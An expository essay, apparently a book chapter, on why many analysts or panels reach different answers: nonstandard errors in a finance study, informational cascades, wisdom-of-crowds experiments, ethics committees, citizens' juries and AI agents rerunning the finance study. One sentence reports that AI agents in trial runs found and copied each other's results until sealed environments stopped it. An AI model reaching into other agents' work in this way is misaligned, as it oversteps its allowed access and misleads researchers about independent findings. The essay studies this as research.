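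For clients' revenue, the most important analytical choice was how to calculate a percentage change when revenue is negative, and many teams may not have noticed they were making it. If revenue goes from −2 to −3, the usual formula gives a change of +50%, because the number has moved further from zero. About 79% of the teams reported such a change as negative and 21% as positive, so this choice reversed the sign of the result.

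Other choices, such as whether to remove outliers or the first and last half hour of trading, hardly changed the estimates for market efficiency.

The multiverse produced a spread about as large as the spread among the real teams, but it predicted individual teams' estimates poorly. It shows that a few forks are enough to cause this much disagreement, but not that they caused it in this case.

### Abstract and concrete questions

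Menkveld and colleagues deliberately mixed abstract and concrete hypotheses, and they conclude that the abstract ones produced more spread in the teams' estimates. "Market efficiency" does not specify a measure or a time scale, so each team had to choose both. Calculating clients' share of volume takes little more than addition, since every record shows whether the trade was for a client. Teams did have to choose between counting contracts and counting euros, but this made almost no difference. The nonstandard error was 6.7 points for market efficiency and 1.2 for client share.

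Abstraction cannot fully explain the difference between the hypotheses, because clients' revenue had the largest spread even though the organisers had defined it in some detail. Part of the difference probably comes from expressing every trend as a percentage change. Percentage changes are unstable when the starting value is close to zero or negative, as revenue often is, whereas a market share is always positive and usually changes slowly.

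The teams did not fully agree on a concrete question either. Each still had to choose a statistical model for the trend, and this affected the results for clients' share of volume more than any other choice did.

### The spread across the four stages

The average interquartile range fell from 7.2 points in stage 1 to 6.2, 4.5 and finally 3.8, a drop of 47.2%. The average interdecile range fell by 68.2%, from 56.3 points to 17.9. Both falls were statistically significant over the whole project, but no single stage's fall met the organisers' threshold of p < 0.005. The data therefore cannot show whether the evaluators' comments, the five best papers or the final chance to revise reduced the spread most.

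Clients' share of volume, the most concrete question, was an exception to the averages. The spread of estimates for it grew from 1.2 points at the beginning to 1.7 at the end. Feedback could also move the median estimate, which for the realised spread went from no change to a fall of 2.3% a year.

Every team received feedback, so the study has no comparison group that had only extra time. Huntington-Klein and Portner had such a group and found no detectable effect of peer review on the spread. A narrower spread also doesn't show whether teams learned something or copied the five papers.

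### The organisers' own fork

According to the abstract of the 2021 version, nonstandard errors are only weakly related to a team's merits, the reproducibility of its results and its peer ratings. According to the published abstract, they are smaller for research that is more reproducible or more highly rated. Both versions analyse the same 164 teams.

The organisers changed their statistical method between the 2021 version and the published one in response to the journal's referees. In 2021 they followed their preregistered analysis plan and defined the nonstandard error as a standard deviation. They measured how far each estimate was from the average for its hypothesis, and used regression to test whether better teams were closer. The published version uses quantile regression, which models how the percentiles of the estimates shift with quality.

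| One standard deviation more of | 2021, all data | 2021, extremes pulled in | 2024, interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team quality | No significant link | 8% less spread (weak evidence) | 2.8% more spread |
| Reproducibility | No significant link | 12% less spread | 25.0% less spread |
| Peer rating | No significant link | No significant link | 33.3% less spread |

The referees had good reason to object to the first method. The average estimate for market efficiency was 446%, so a team that reported −1% was 447 points from the centre and one that reported −20% was 466 points away. This made the sensible and the doubtful estimates look almost equally wrong. But the 2021 version also included an analysis that dealt with the outliers by replacing the most extreme 2.5% of estimates at each end with less extreme values. That analysis still showed no significant link with peer ratings,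 which have the strongest link in the published version.

Menkveld and colleagues compare the two versions in an appendix and argue that the effect sizes are close. By their calculation, a 10% increase in reproducibility goes with 1.2% less spread in the old analysis and 1.1% less in the new one. They make a similar case for the effect of feedback. The old method gave a fall of 8.5% in the raw data and 53.5% with the extremes pulled in, compared with 47.2% in the published version. So the estimates may have changed less than the conclusion did. They add that the referees' comments probably reduced the nonstandard error of the study itself, but nobody can check this because only one team analysed the results from all the teams.

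The link between high peer ratings and similar estimates has another weakness. It may arise partly because the evaluators saw each team's results before rating its paper and would naturally mark down a paper that reported an absurd trend.

In the 2021 version, nine teams scored high on every measure of quality, but two of them found significant trends in opposite directions for the spread that clients paid.

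### What the measure leaves out

The nonstandard error is zero if every researcher makes the same choices, even if those choices are wrong. The trend in clients' share of volume shows how teams could agree on a misleading result. In the final stage, the median team found a fall of 2.9% a year, and 123 teams found a significant fall. But many institutions became members of the exchange during these years, and their trades then moved from the client category to the members' own accounts. If that relabelling had caused the whole decline, nearly all the teams would have agreed on a trend that did not reflect any change in how investors trade. The spread of the estimates could not have revealed this problem, but the organisers ruled it out by asking Deutsche Börse.

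The measure does not identify the best estimate either. The median reflects the choices these researchers made, and it would move if the organisers had recruited people with different research habits. The measure also does not separate defensible choices from mistakes, although the organisers prefer the word "erratic". An independent agency reran the teams' code and gave it an average reproducibility score of 64.5 out of 100. Most code reproduced its results either almost perfectly or barely at all, so some of the spread must come from errors that the teams would have wanted to correct.

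Menkveld and colleagues think their figures are probably an upper limit for published research, which usually goes through more rounds of comment. They add that searching for significant results may also bias published estimates and narrow their spread, in which case a smaller nonstandard error would be a bad sign.

### Larger panels and shared figures

The model suggests that by enlarging its panel, a health service would get a more precise estimate of what people think after talking to a particular adviser. Suppose the extra years of life that residents require before putting a younger patient first have a standard deviation of six years. The average answer of twelve randomly chosen residents would typically differ from that of the whole population by 6/√12, or about 1.7 years. With 1,200 residents, the difference would be about 0.17 years. But if the adviser raises everyone's answer by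 three years, the average will be three years too high in both cases. Only panels with other advisers can show how much the choice of adviser matters.

Even those panels could agree because they share an error. If every adviser takes the drug's benefits from the same outdated trial, the panels' averages may be close together and all wrong. Someone would have to check the figures with the people who ran the trial, much as the organisers checked the client records with the exchange.

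## Whether analysts who converge have learned or copied

By the end of their project, the 164 finance teams had nearly halved the average spread of their estimates. Convergence like this can come from learning, where people change their analysis because they have seen a better reason, or from herding, where they change it because others have already settled on something else. Both shrink the spread, so the spread alone cannot show which one happened.

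Whether analysts learned or copied affects how much evidence their final agreement provides. The agreement of 100 analysts is good evidence for a conclusion if each of them examined the argument and accepted it, but if 98 of them followed the first two, it provides about as much evidence as the opinion of two people.

### How a group settles on the wrong answer

In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee published a model showing that people who reason perfectly well can still herd. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published another that year in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In an informational cascade, a person's best choice is to follow those who chose before them, whatever their own information suggests.

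Suppose one of two restaurants is better, and people choose between them one at a time. Each person has a private tip that is right two times in three. Everyone can see where earlier people went, but not what their tips were.

1. The first person follows her tip.
2. The second person can infer her tip from her choice. If his own tip agrees, he goes to the same restaurant. If it disagrees, the two tips cancel out, and we can assume that he then follows his own.
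3. If the first two people chose the same restaurant, the third knows that two tips favour it. Even if her own tip favours the other one, the count is two to one, so she joins them.
4. The fourth person knows that the third would have joined whatever her tip was, so her choice gives him no new information. He joins too, and so does everyone after him.

If the first two people disagree, their tips cancel out and the third person starts afresh. The first two are both right with probability (2/3)² = 4/9 and both wrong with probability (1/3)² = 1/9. In the other cases the process starts again with the next pair, so the probability that the group settles on the worse restaurant is

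(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

The cascade is more accurate than one tip, which is wrong a third of the time, but much less accurate than pooling the tips, because it uses only two of them. If 100 people announced their tips, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand times.

How often groups settle on the worse restaurant depends on what people do when the evidence is balanced. If each tip is right with probability p and people follow their own tips when the evidence is balanced, the group settles on the better restaurant with probability p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). In the 1992 model, they toss a coin instead, and the probability is p(p + 1)/(2(1 − p + p²)). When p = 2/3, the coin toss raises the share of groups that go wrong from one in five to two in seven, because the second person's choice becomes a less reliable sign of his tip.

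Once a cascade has started, everyone in the group agrees, whether they are right or wrong, so only comparison with other groups can reveal an error. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts in which people downloaded songs after seeing what others in the same online market had chosen. The correlation between different markets' song rankings was low.

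Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on so little evidence. Suppose someone publishes one new tip in favour of the empty restaurant. The count is now two to one, and the next person whose own tip favours the empty restaurant brings it to a two-two tie. That person follows their own tip, so choices start to carry information again.

A choice between two options doesn't show how sure each person is. On a continuous scale, people with different tips usually give slightly different answers, so later people can keep learning from them. (Banerjee's model is an exception, because only the exactly right answer earns anything.) For the drug panel, this is another reason to ask residents for a number of years as well as a vote.

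### Estimates made after seeing other people's answers

Questions with known answers let researchers check whether a group that converges also gets closer to the truth. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich questions such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006 (198). The students worked in groups of 12, in separate cubicles, and gave five successive estimates for each question. They were paid for accuracy. Between estimates they saw the group's average, everyone's answers, or nothing.

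When students could see other people's answers, their estimates converged, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, and the students became more confident.

An identity called the diversity prediction theorem describes how this can happen:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates

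Suppose the truth is 10 and three people estimate 4, 8 and 12. Their average is 8, which has a squared error of 4. This equals the average of their individual squared errors, 14.7, minus the variance of their estimates, 10.7. After seeing each other's answers, they move to 7, 8 and 9. The average is still 8, so its squared error is still 4, but the variance has fallen to 0.7 and the average individual squared error to 4.7. The three people are closer to the truth on average, yet someone who sees only their final answers would probably rule out 10.

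In *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, the network researcher Joshua Becker (2018) therefore objects to the claim that social influence undermines a group. He points out that if the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, the members must have become more accurate on average. He adds that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement in the group's estimate. The arithmetic is right, but the gain in accuracy is weak evidence of learning, since the three people in the example improved just by moving towards the middle.

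Becker's own experiment, published with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola in 2017, gives better evidence. Its 1,360 participants estimated things like the number of calories in a plate of food. Of these, 1,040 were in online networks of 40 people. They gave an estimate alone, then revised it twice after seeing the average answer of the people they were linked to. In half of the networks everyone had the same number of links, and in the other half one randomly chosen person had far more than the rest. The other 320 participants revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's.

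The spread of estimates fell by 43% in the equal networks and by 42% in the centralised ones. But the error of the group's average fell by 10% in the equal networks and did not reliably change in the centralised ones, a difference that could not be seen from the spread alone. In the centralised networks, the error fell by 43% when the central person's first estimate pulled the group towards the truth, and rose when it pulled the group away. Among people who revised alone, the spread fell by only 3% and the group's average did not improve.

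The equal networks improved because people with accurate first estimates revised them less, which gave those estimates more weight in the result. *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* reports the same pattern among clinicians, with the less accurate ones revising more.

The two experiments don't really contradict each other. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a simulation to argue that whether influence helps or harms is an "ill-defined" question, because the answer depends on how diverse and accurate the group is at the start. In Becker's results, it also depends on who influences whom.

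Becker's participants became more accurate after seeing only other people's answers, never their reasons, which complicates the distinction between learning and herding. Moving towards other people can therefore be sensible when those who know least move most. But on a moral question, nobody can check who knows least. An adviser that talks to every resident is also in much the same position as the central person in Becker's unequal networks, so it could make a panel more united without making it wiser.

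### The finance study with 150 AI agents

In March 2026 Gao and Xiao repeated the design of the futures-market study with 150 AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models, 100 on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6. Each agent analysed the same 7 billion records of trades and price quotes from 2015 to 2024 for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, and tested six hypotheses like those the human teams had received. The agents worked in sealed computing environments because, in trial runs without them, agents had found and copied one another's results.

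In the first of three stages, the agents worked alone. In the second, two other agents rated each report and criticised it in writing, and the original agent revised its work. In the third, every agent received the five highest-rated reports and revised again. The experiment took about 25 hours and cost $1,558, while Gao and Xiao estimate that the human study took roughly 27 years of work.

The table shows the first stage. The medians are in percent a year and the ranges in percentage points.

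| Feature of the market | Median | Interquartile range | Fork that explains most variance | Share explained | Interquartile range among agents that chose the same option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | Whether to ignore the sign of a correlation | 17% | 1.45 to 2.73 |
| Quoted spread | −6.21 | 0.43 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% | 0.003 to 0.11 |
| Realised spread | 4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% | 1.26 to 3.26 |
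| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% | 0.11 to 0.25 |
| Volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | Logarithms or raw values | 21% | 0.005 to 0.12 |
| Price impact of trades | −10.31 | 10.34 | Which measure to use | 62% | 1.35 to 2.59 |

(The last range leaves out a measure that only six agents chose.)

For three of the six features, a single fork explains most of the variance, whereas the recorded decisions in the immigration study explained almost none. Trading volume is the clearest case. The median agent that counted dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, and the median agent that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be true, because fewer shares can change hands for more money if the share price goes up. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, so p-values would not have revealed the disagreement.

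A fork can matter even if it explains little of the variance. The choice between logarithms and raw values explains only 21% of the variance for volatility, but agents that made the same choice got almost identical results. A few extreme estimates, which the interquartile range ignores, probably produced most of the variance.

Written review led to a lot of revision but no convergence. In the second stage, 42% of the agents changed a measure, while the interquartile range changed by less than 11% for every hypothesis. Across the six hypotheses, 28% of the estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it. When Huntington-Klein and Portner randomly assigned peer review among economists, it had no detectable effect on the spread either.

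The top-rated reports had a much larger effect. Among agents that converged on the same type of measure, the interquartile range fell by 80 to 99%. Many agents had first measured market efficiency with autocorrelation, which is how well one price change predicts the next. Of these, 71% switched to the measure in the top-rated reports, the variance ratio, which compares price changes over short and long intervals.

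Of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao call this a near-random reshuffle and conclude that the agents had agreed on "whom to copy rather than on what is correct".

The figure of 80 to 99% applies only to the spread within groups of agents that used the same type of measure. Across all the agents, the spread rose for some hypotheses and fell for others. The swap over volume shows why. In the first stage, about 90 agents counted dollars and 60 counted shares. If the split was still similar when the agents saw the top-rated reports, the swap would have left about 50 counting dollars and 100 counting shares. About 120 of the 150 agents would have switched measures, but they would still have disagreed about which one to use.

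The swap is good evidence against learning, since a sound argument for one measure should have moved agents toward that measure. Simple copying doesn't explain it well either, because every agent saw the same five reports. Copying should also have moved them in one direction, unless the reports used both measures and agents tended to pick whichever they had not tried.

The evidence on market efficiency is also ambiguous. Agents may have switched to the variance ratio because the highly rated reports used it, or because those reports gave good reasons for it. No agents went through a third round without seeing the reports, but written review had not narrowed the spread, which suggests that another chance to revise would not have been enough to narrow it.

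Gao and Xiao also ran the first stage with 35 agents built on OpenAI's Codex models. These agents and the Claude agents agreed closely where the question left little room for choice. For example, both groups had a median trend of −6.2% a year for the quoted spread. But 34 of the 35 OpenAI agents measured volume in shares, so their interquartile range for volume was 1.7 points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. The one that measured volume in dollars found a rise of 5.8%, close to the figure from the Claude agents that also used dollars.

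The agents had no contact in the first stage, so neither learning nor herding can explain why the OpenAI agents agreed about volume. They probably agreed because similar training gave them the same habits. The Claude models had habits too, since 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation for market efficiency and every Opus agent used the variance ratio.

Using models from several companies may therefore help, but perhaps not in proportion to the number of models. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families amounted to about two independent votes after researchers accounted for the judges' shared errors.

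### Tests that separate learning from copying

An organiser can randomise the examples that analysts see. In the volume case, half the agents could receive five reports that count dollars and the other half five equally good reports that count shares. If each half adopts the measure it saw, the agents are following the examples. If both halves move towards the same measure, the arguments in the reports have probably persuaded them.

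The organiser can also give some analysts only the conclusions from the examples and others only the reasoning. Cascade theory makes a similar comparison. According to the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, people who see only earlier choices can get stuck on the wrong option, while people who also see the private information behind those choices eventually settle on the right one. Showing the same report with and without its high rating would measure how much analysts defer to ratings.

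Another test is to ask people for reasons before and after they see each other's work. Reasons given afterwards are weak evidence by themselves, because people can copy a justification along with a conclusion.

Understanding is harder to fake on a new case. Suppose a resident says she now puts younger patients first because they gain more years of life. The organiser could describe an older patient who would gain more years than a younger one. If she has accepted the reason, she should favour the older patient or explain what else matters to her. If she has only adopted the panel's conclusion, she may still favour the younger one. The organiser should also record how confident people are each time, since the Zurich students became more confident without their groups becoming more accurate.

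Questions with known answers can show whether participants move towards the truth, and whether those who started furthest from it move most. The finance agents could analyse simulated market data with a trend the organiser had built in. A drug panel could answer factual questions about survival rates, on some of which the adviser gives a wrong figure that is corrected afterwards.

Some of the questions should suggest a single compelling but incorrect answer. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports that groups easily went wrong on such questions. Participants could also answer that they were not sure, and those who did so at first learned more than those who began with a confident wrong answer. A panel that does well on factual questions may still herd on questions of value. Lorenz and colleagues expect herding to be stronger on questions without a correct answer, though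 they did not test this.

Finally, the organiser can keep some groups isolated. If one group in five settles on the wrong answer, as in the restaurant example, three isolated groups will disagree 48% of the time, and ten will disagree 89% of the time. The isolation has to cover the adviser as well as the residents.

The order of speaking within a panel matters too. The 2021 survey mentions that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the most respected members from influencing the others' votes. Residents could vote in secret for the same reason.

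The organiser should not tell panels how earlier ones voted, except as part of a test. A panel told that the first two both prioritised younger patients is in the same position as the third person choosing a restaurant. If it and every later panel follow the first two, the organiser will have 36 matching verdicts that rest on the deliberations of two panels.

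## One moral case before many panels

A few researchers have put one moral case to several groups that had no contact with one another. The groups were mock juries, medical ethics committees and citizens' juries. None had an AI adviser, but these projects come closest to rerunning the drug weekend with different residents.

### Agreement on blame, disagreement on money

American juries can order a defendant to pay punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) gave personal-injury cases to about 3,000 people in about 500 mock juries. They compared the punishment jurors favoured before discussion with the jury's decision afterwards, both in dollars and on a rating scale.

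The study belongs to a larger research programme that involved more than 600 mock juries and 8,000 people, according to *Punitive Damages*, Harvard Law School's summary of the book about the programme. Juries tended to agree in their moral judgments of the defendant's conduct, but their awards were erratic.

The scale is probably part of the explanation. A rating scale has an upper limit, while dollars have none, and jurors share no rule for turning blame into money. Suppose two juries rate a company's conduct 6 out of 8. If one awards $200,000 for a 6 and the other awards $5 million, their awards differ 25-fold although they agree about the conduct. The amount the plaintiff asked for also influenced the jurors in these experiments, as one would expect of people who lack a rule of their own.

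Discussion made the awards larger. For example, if six jurors privately favoured $0, $50,000, $100,000, $200,000, $400,000 and $1 million, their median would be $150,000, but after talking they might settle on $500,000. Sunstein and colleagues call this increase a severity shift and attribute it to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a higher award persuade people more than arguments for a lower one. By contrast, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones, so juries became more extreme in whichever direction they already leaned.

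Discussion also made the awards less predictable. They varied more after deliberation than before, as Feigenson also notes in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, a review of the book. If juries had averaged the independent opinions of six people, the standard deviation of awards across juries would have been 1/√6, or about 41%, of the standard deviation across individuals. Deliberation therefore does not reliably average out panel members' quirks.

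This complicates asking residents how many extra years of life would justify putting a younger patient first. Years have a more definite meaning than punitive dollars, and a patient can gain only so many, so the answers should vary less than the awards did. But residents may still agree about the strength of a younger patient's claim and differ in how they convert it into years. The organiser could also ask for a rating and compare the spread of the two answers. The adviser should avoid suggesting a figure, since even "say, ten years" could influence the answers as the plaintiff's request influenced the awards.

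### Twelve ethics committees and one trial

In the United Kingdom, a medical trial that runs in many hospitals needs approval from only one research ethics committee, so researchers usually don't learn what another committee would have decided. In *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) sent the same application to 12 committees. Nine approved the trial and three refused it.

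The trial concerned premature babies who need blood transfusions. Some doctors stop milk feeds during a transfusion because they fear feeding could cause a dangerous gut disease, while others think stopping is riskier. The trial would randomly assign babies to one practice or the other and take its data from hospital records. Parents would get a two-page information sheet, which said that care outside the trial might involve more risk. Consent would be opt-out, so staff would explain the trial and then enrol the baby unless the parents objected.

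The Health Research Authority, which oversees the committees, invited 88 of them to take part in a test of consistency, and 27 agreed. The committees chosen did not know which application was the test. The researchers gave every committee the same information in reply, and defended the four unusual features whenever a committee challenged them.

| Feature of the trial | Committees that raised a concern | Outcome |
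|---|---|---|
| Data from hospital records | 0 | All accepted it |
| Two-page information sheet | 2 | Both accepted it after an explanation |
| Sentence about the risk of care outside the trial | 10 | Nine accepted the same milder sentence, and one refused the trial without further discussion |
| Opt-out consent | 8 | Five approved the trial and three refused it |

(These counts come from the committees' comments. The paper's summary gives one committee for the information sheet and nine for consent.)

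Much of the variation concerned paperwork. Eleven committees asked for changes to between one and seven documents, and the researchers' written replies ranged from 164 to 5,227 words. One committee wanted the information sheet rewritten to follow official guidance, while another found the same two-page sheet too long and complex. Of the eight committees with concerns about consent, three wanted only a better record of the parents' decision, such as a form the parents could keep.

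The other five committees questioned opt-out consent itself. Two of them later accepted it, including one that had at first called it a "subtle push" towards taking part. The other three refused, for different reasons. One did not recognise opt-out consent at all and called it recruitment without consent. Another held that researchers should ask for consent whenever they have the opportunity. The third accepted that opt-out consent could be justified elsewhere, but thought that here it would suggest to parents that the trial carried no risk. So the paperwork accounted for many of the differences between committees, but all three refusals were based on moral objections.

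Of the 66 possible pairs of committees, 27 (41%) reached opposite decisions. Three of the 12 committees refused, and with so small a sample, the 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate runs from about 5% to 57%.

Gale and colleagues find the refusals worrying, partly because parents had helped to design the trial and considered opt-out consent appropriate. But the trial was the researchers' own, and the parents' support does not settle the moral objections of the committees that refused. The study shows that the committees disagreed, but not which of them were right.

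Other evidence supports the distinction between paperwork and substance. Trial staff interviewed for *Using evidence when planning for trial recruitment* said that inconsistencies between committees tended to involve subtle changes to the wording of documents or the method of approach. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* argues that checklists and standard procedures help with common problems like these, but that consistency is harder to achieve on the more abstract ethical problems committees face as new kinds of research appear.

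Gale and colleagues advise researchers who are still refused after defending their approach to apply to another committee, as official guidance allows. If a quarter of committees would refuse and each decided independently, 15 out of 16 applicants would have an approval within two attempts. Reapplying resembles fishing for a significant result, because an approval looks the same whether it came from the first committee or the second. An organiser who reruns the drug weekend should publish every panel's verdict, including those that came before the one the health service prefers.

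In India, every hospital in a trial has its own committee review the same plan, so the same ethical judgment is routinely rerun. In the survey *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, only 21% of researchers and 31% of committee members wanted to keep this arrangement. Separate reviews can also be slow. *IRB challenges in multisite studies* cites an estimate that they delayed one national study by six to eight months. Most people in the Indian survey wanted a committee that approves a trial to send extracts of its decision to the others. That would probably save work, but later committees could then follow earlier ones instead of judging the plan independently.

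### Citizens' juries in pairs

A citizens' jury is a group of people, chosen to resemble the wider population, who spend several days hearing expert witnesses, discussing a policy question and voting on it. This is close to the drug weekend, except that the experts are human. Organisers sometimes run two juries with the same programme and different people.

Tully, Bozentko and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records*, describe a pair of three-day juries in Greater Manchester, each with 17 members. The question was whether a health service body should be allowed to link patients' records, without names or addresses, for research and similar purposes. The majorities in both juries gave the same answers:

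- The body should be allowed to create the records (17–0 in jury 1 and 13–4 in jury 2).
- Patients should have a choice, and not merely be told about the plan (9–8 and 12–5).
- The choice should be to opt out and not to opt in (16–1 and 12–5).

The largest gap in the first vote is not remarkable, because dividing the 34 jurors into two groups at random would put all four opponents in the same group about one time in ten. In the second vote, one juror in jury 1 could have reversed the majority.

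Before and after the programme, jurors also filled in a questionnaire asking who should have access to the records. The table shows how many of the 17 members of each jury said yes.

| Who would use the records | Jury 1, before | Jury 1, after | Jury 2, before | Jury 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health service staff deciding which services to fund | 10 | 15 | 7 | 17 |
| Health service staff studying prescriptions | 15 | 15 | 14 | 17 |
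| University staff studying prescriptions | 9 | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Local authorities planning care homes | 4 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| A company comparing deaths after surgery for a hospital | 5 | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| An insurer setting premiums | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| A drug company considering research on a new drug | 7 | 12 | 5 | 10 |

Both juries became more willing to share. Across the seven users, the proportion of yes answers rose from 44% to 67% in jury 1 and from 39% to 60% in jury 2. But the average gap between the juries barely narrowed, from 2.7 jurors before the programme to 2.4 after it. At the end, their majorities differed on two users, the local authorities and the company comparing deaths. Both times the vote was 10–7 in one jury and 6–11 in the other. The two juries gave very similar reasons, chiefly public benefit, so they seem to have disagreed about how much benefit was enough.

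The shared movement could have come from the facts or from the way the programme presented them, since both juries had the same witnesses and facilitators. A second pair of juries with other witnesses could have tested this. Tully and colleagues took precautions, including having an independent panel review the materials, but a few jurors still reported bias. One suspected that differences in the quality of the presentations were a deliberate attempt to manipulate the jury. Matching the juries on their prior views about privacy also made agreement between them more likely.

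The form of the question also mattered. On the third day, eight members of jury 1 voted that the body need only publish its plans, without giving patients a choice. In the questionnaire at the end of that day, which offered all the options together, only two of the 17 chose that option. This drop of six within one jury was larger than the difference of three between the two juries in the vote. Some jurors had changed their minds during the discussion, so the form of the question may not explain the whole drop.

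van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on a pair of five-day juries in Manchester and Coventry, with 18 members each. They considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes them less accurate. Jurors chose between three imaginary systems in four settings. The table combines the votes of both juries.

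| Setting | Full explanation, less accurate than experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The two juries voted similarly in every setting except recruitment, where the Manchester jury split 6–6–6 and 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the system with a partial explanation. Across both juries, 20 of 36 jurors chose that system, a modest majority that did not exist in Manchester.

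Dividing the 36 jurors at random would produce a gap as large as the one in the recruitment setting about one time in 57. A gap could have appeared in any of four settings, so the chance of at least one that large is roughly 7%. The gap may therefore reflect luck in who was recruited to each jury, or the Coventry jurors may have influenced one another. Two juries are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

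*Sharing administrative health data with private industry* describes another pair of juries, held in Australia, on whether governments should share health data with companies. But two juries on related questions are not always a rerun. *Exploring Consent to Use Real-World Data in Lung Cancer Radiotherapy* describes a two-day jury in 2022 that followed a one-day jury of ten patients and carers in 2020. The organisers used the earlier jury to shape the later one's questions, so agreement between the two would not be independent.

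### The same moral question in different words

In all these projects, the organisers wrote the case once and gave every panel the same text. Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests*, instead kept each question the same and varied the text. They asked 15 teams to design short online studies of five research questions, three of them about moral judgment. The teams worked separately and did not know what the original researchers had found. They produced 64 sets of materials, 12 or 13 for each question.

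The organisers then randomly assigned participants to the different versions, in two rounds of about 7,500 people each. Because assignment was random, differences in results between versions within a round cannot be due to who saw them, except by chance.

| Moral claim | Average effect, round 1 | Average effect, round 2 | Variation between versions due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People praise someone who keeps working without needing the money | d = 0.33 | d = 0.24 | 6% and 9% |
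| An athlete's drug use seems worse if it breaks the sport's rules than if it breaks the law | d = 0.07 | d = 0.03 | 12% and 22% |
| People who judge by duties and not by outcomes are happier | r = 0.06 | r = 0.03 | 24% and 14% |

(Here d is Cohen's d, and r is a correlation.)

For four of the five questions, different versions gave statistically significant effects in opposite directions. In the second round, this happened for three of the five. The question about athletes had the narrowest range, but its second-round estimates still ran from −0.37 to 0.26.

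When Landy and colleagues combined the two rounds, the original materials reproduced the original findings for all five questions. But the average across all versions of the materials supported only two of the five claims. A researcher who had only repeated the original studies with new participants would have called all five claims sound.

One of the unsupported claims, though not about moral judgment, shows how a question's wording can affect the answers. The original questionnaire asked people whether they "sometimes" had prejudiced gut reactions that they did not necessarily agree with, and most said yes. Landy and colleagues suspect that these qualifications made it easy to agree. When other teams wrote their own questions, people did not generally admit to such prejudice.

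The results of individual versions were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.92 between the effects in the two rounds, although some of that reflects differences between the five questions rather than between versions of one question. So the wording of a moral case can have a lasting effect that reruns with the same text will never reveal. If 36 panels read the same description of the drug and agree, they may agree because of the description.

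Choosing a skilled author would probably not solve the problem. No team was consistently better than the others at finding the predicted effects, and leaving out the 18 sets of materials that outside scientists rated least informative made little difference to the results. But 141 scientists who read the materials could partly forecast the results, even for different versions of the same question.

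An organiser could use both findings. One description of the drug case might give only ages and survival figures, while another describes a retired bus driver of 71 who has paid into the service for fifty years. People who disagree about how much age should matter could write several descriptions without knowing what verdict the organiser expects. Outsiders could then predict which way each description would push a panel, and the organiser could avoid relying on one that nearly all of them expect to push panels toward the same verdict.

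The comparison with panels is limited because participants answered alone, in studies of five minutes or less, and most results measured differences between two conditions, not verdicts. Over a weekend, residents might weaken the effect of wording by asking about the patients the description leaves out, or strengthen it by talking one another into a more extreme position, as the mock juries did. Some versions may also have asked different questions, as the red-card teams did.

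### Few panels and several differences at once

These projects cannot show how much of the variation came from any one source. The ethics committees differed in their members, their experience of research on children, and whether the researchers attended the meeting. Of the six committees that specialised in research on children, one refused the trial, compared with two of the other six, but there were too few committees for this difference to mean much. The two juries on AI differed in both their members and their city. The same panel might also have decided differently on another day.

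The bigger gap is that neither pair of citizens' juries varied the expert witnesses, so neither can show how much different experts would have changed the verdict.

Two panels also give a very imprecise estimate of how much results vary. If panel results follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.45 to 32 times the observed value. Matching verdicts are weak evidence of consistency too, because two panels that were each equally likely to vote either way would agree half the time. Only the mock-jury project had hundreds of panels, and its question about money may have produced much more variation than a yes-or-no question about a drug would.

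## Replacing the AI in analyses and in moral advice

The paired citizens' juries had different members but the same expert witnesses. The opposite experiment, changing only the adviser, is hard to run with human experts. It is easier with AI, because an organiser can restart the same system with different instructions. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) did this with data analysis in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, where the AI agents work alone and no human reactions complicate the comparison.

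### One dataset, five sets of instructions

Bertran and colleagues used three datasets. The first was the football data. The second came from a randomised trial of AI coding tools, and the agents had to test whether the tools make programmers slower. The third came from American election surveys, and the agents had to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that match their ideology more closely. The organisers fixed the estimand for each question, which removed the ambiguity that Auspurg and Brüderl had found in the red-card study.

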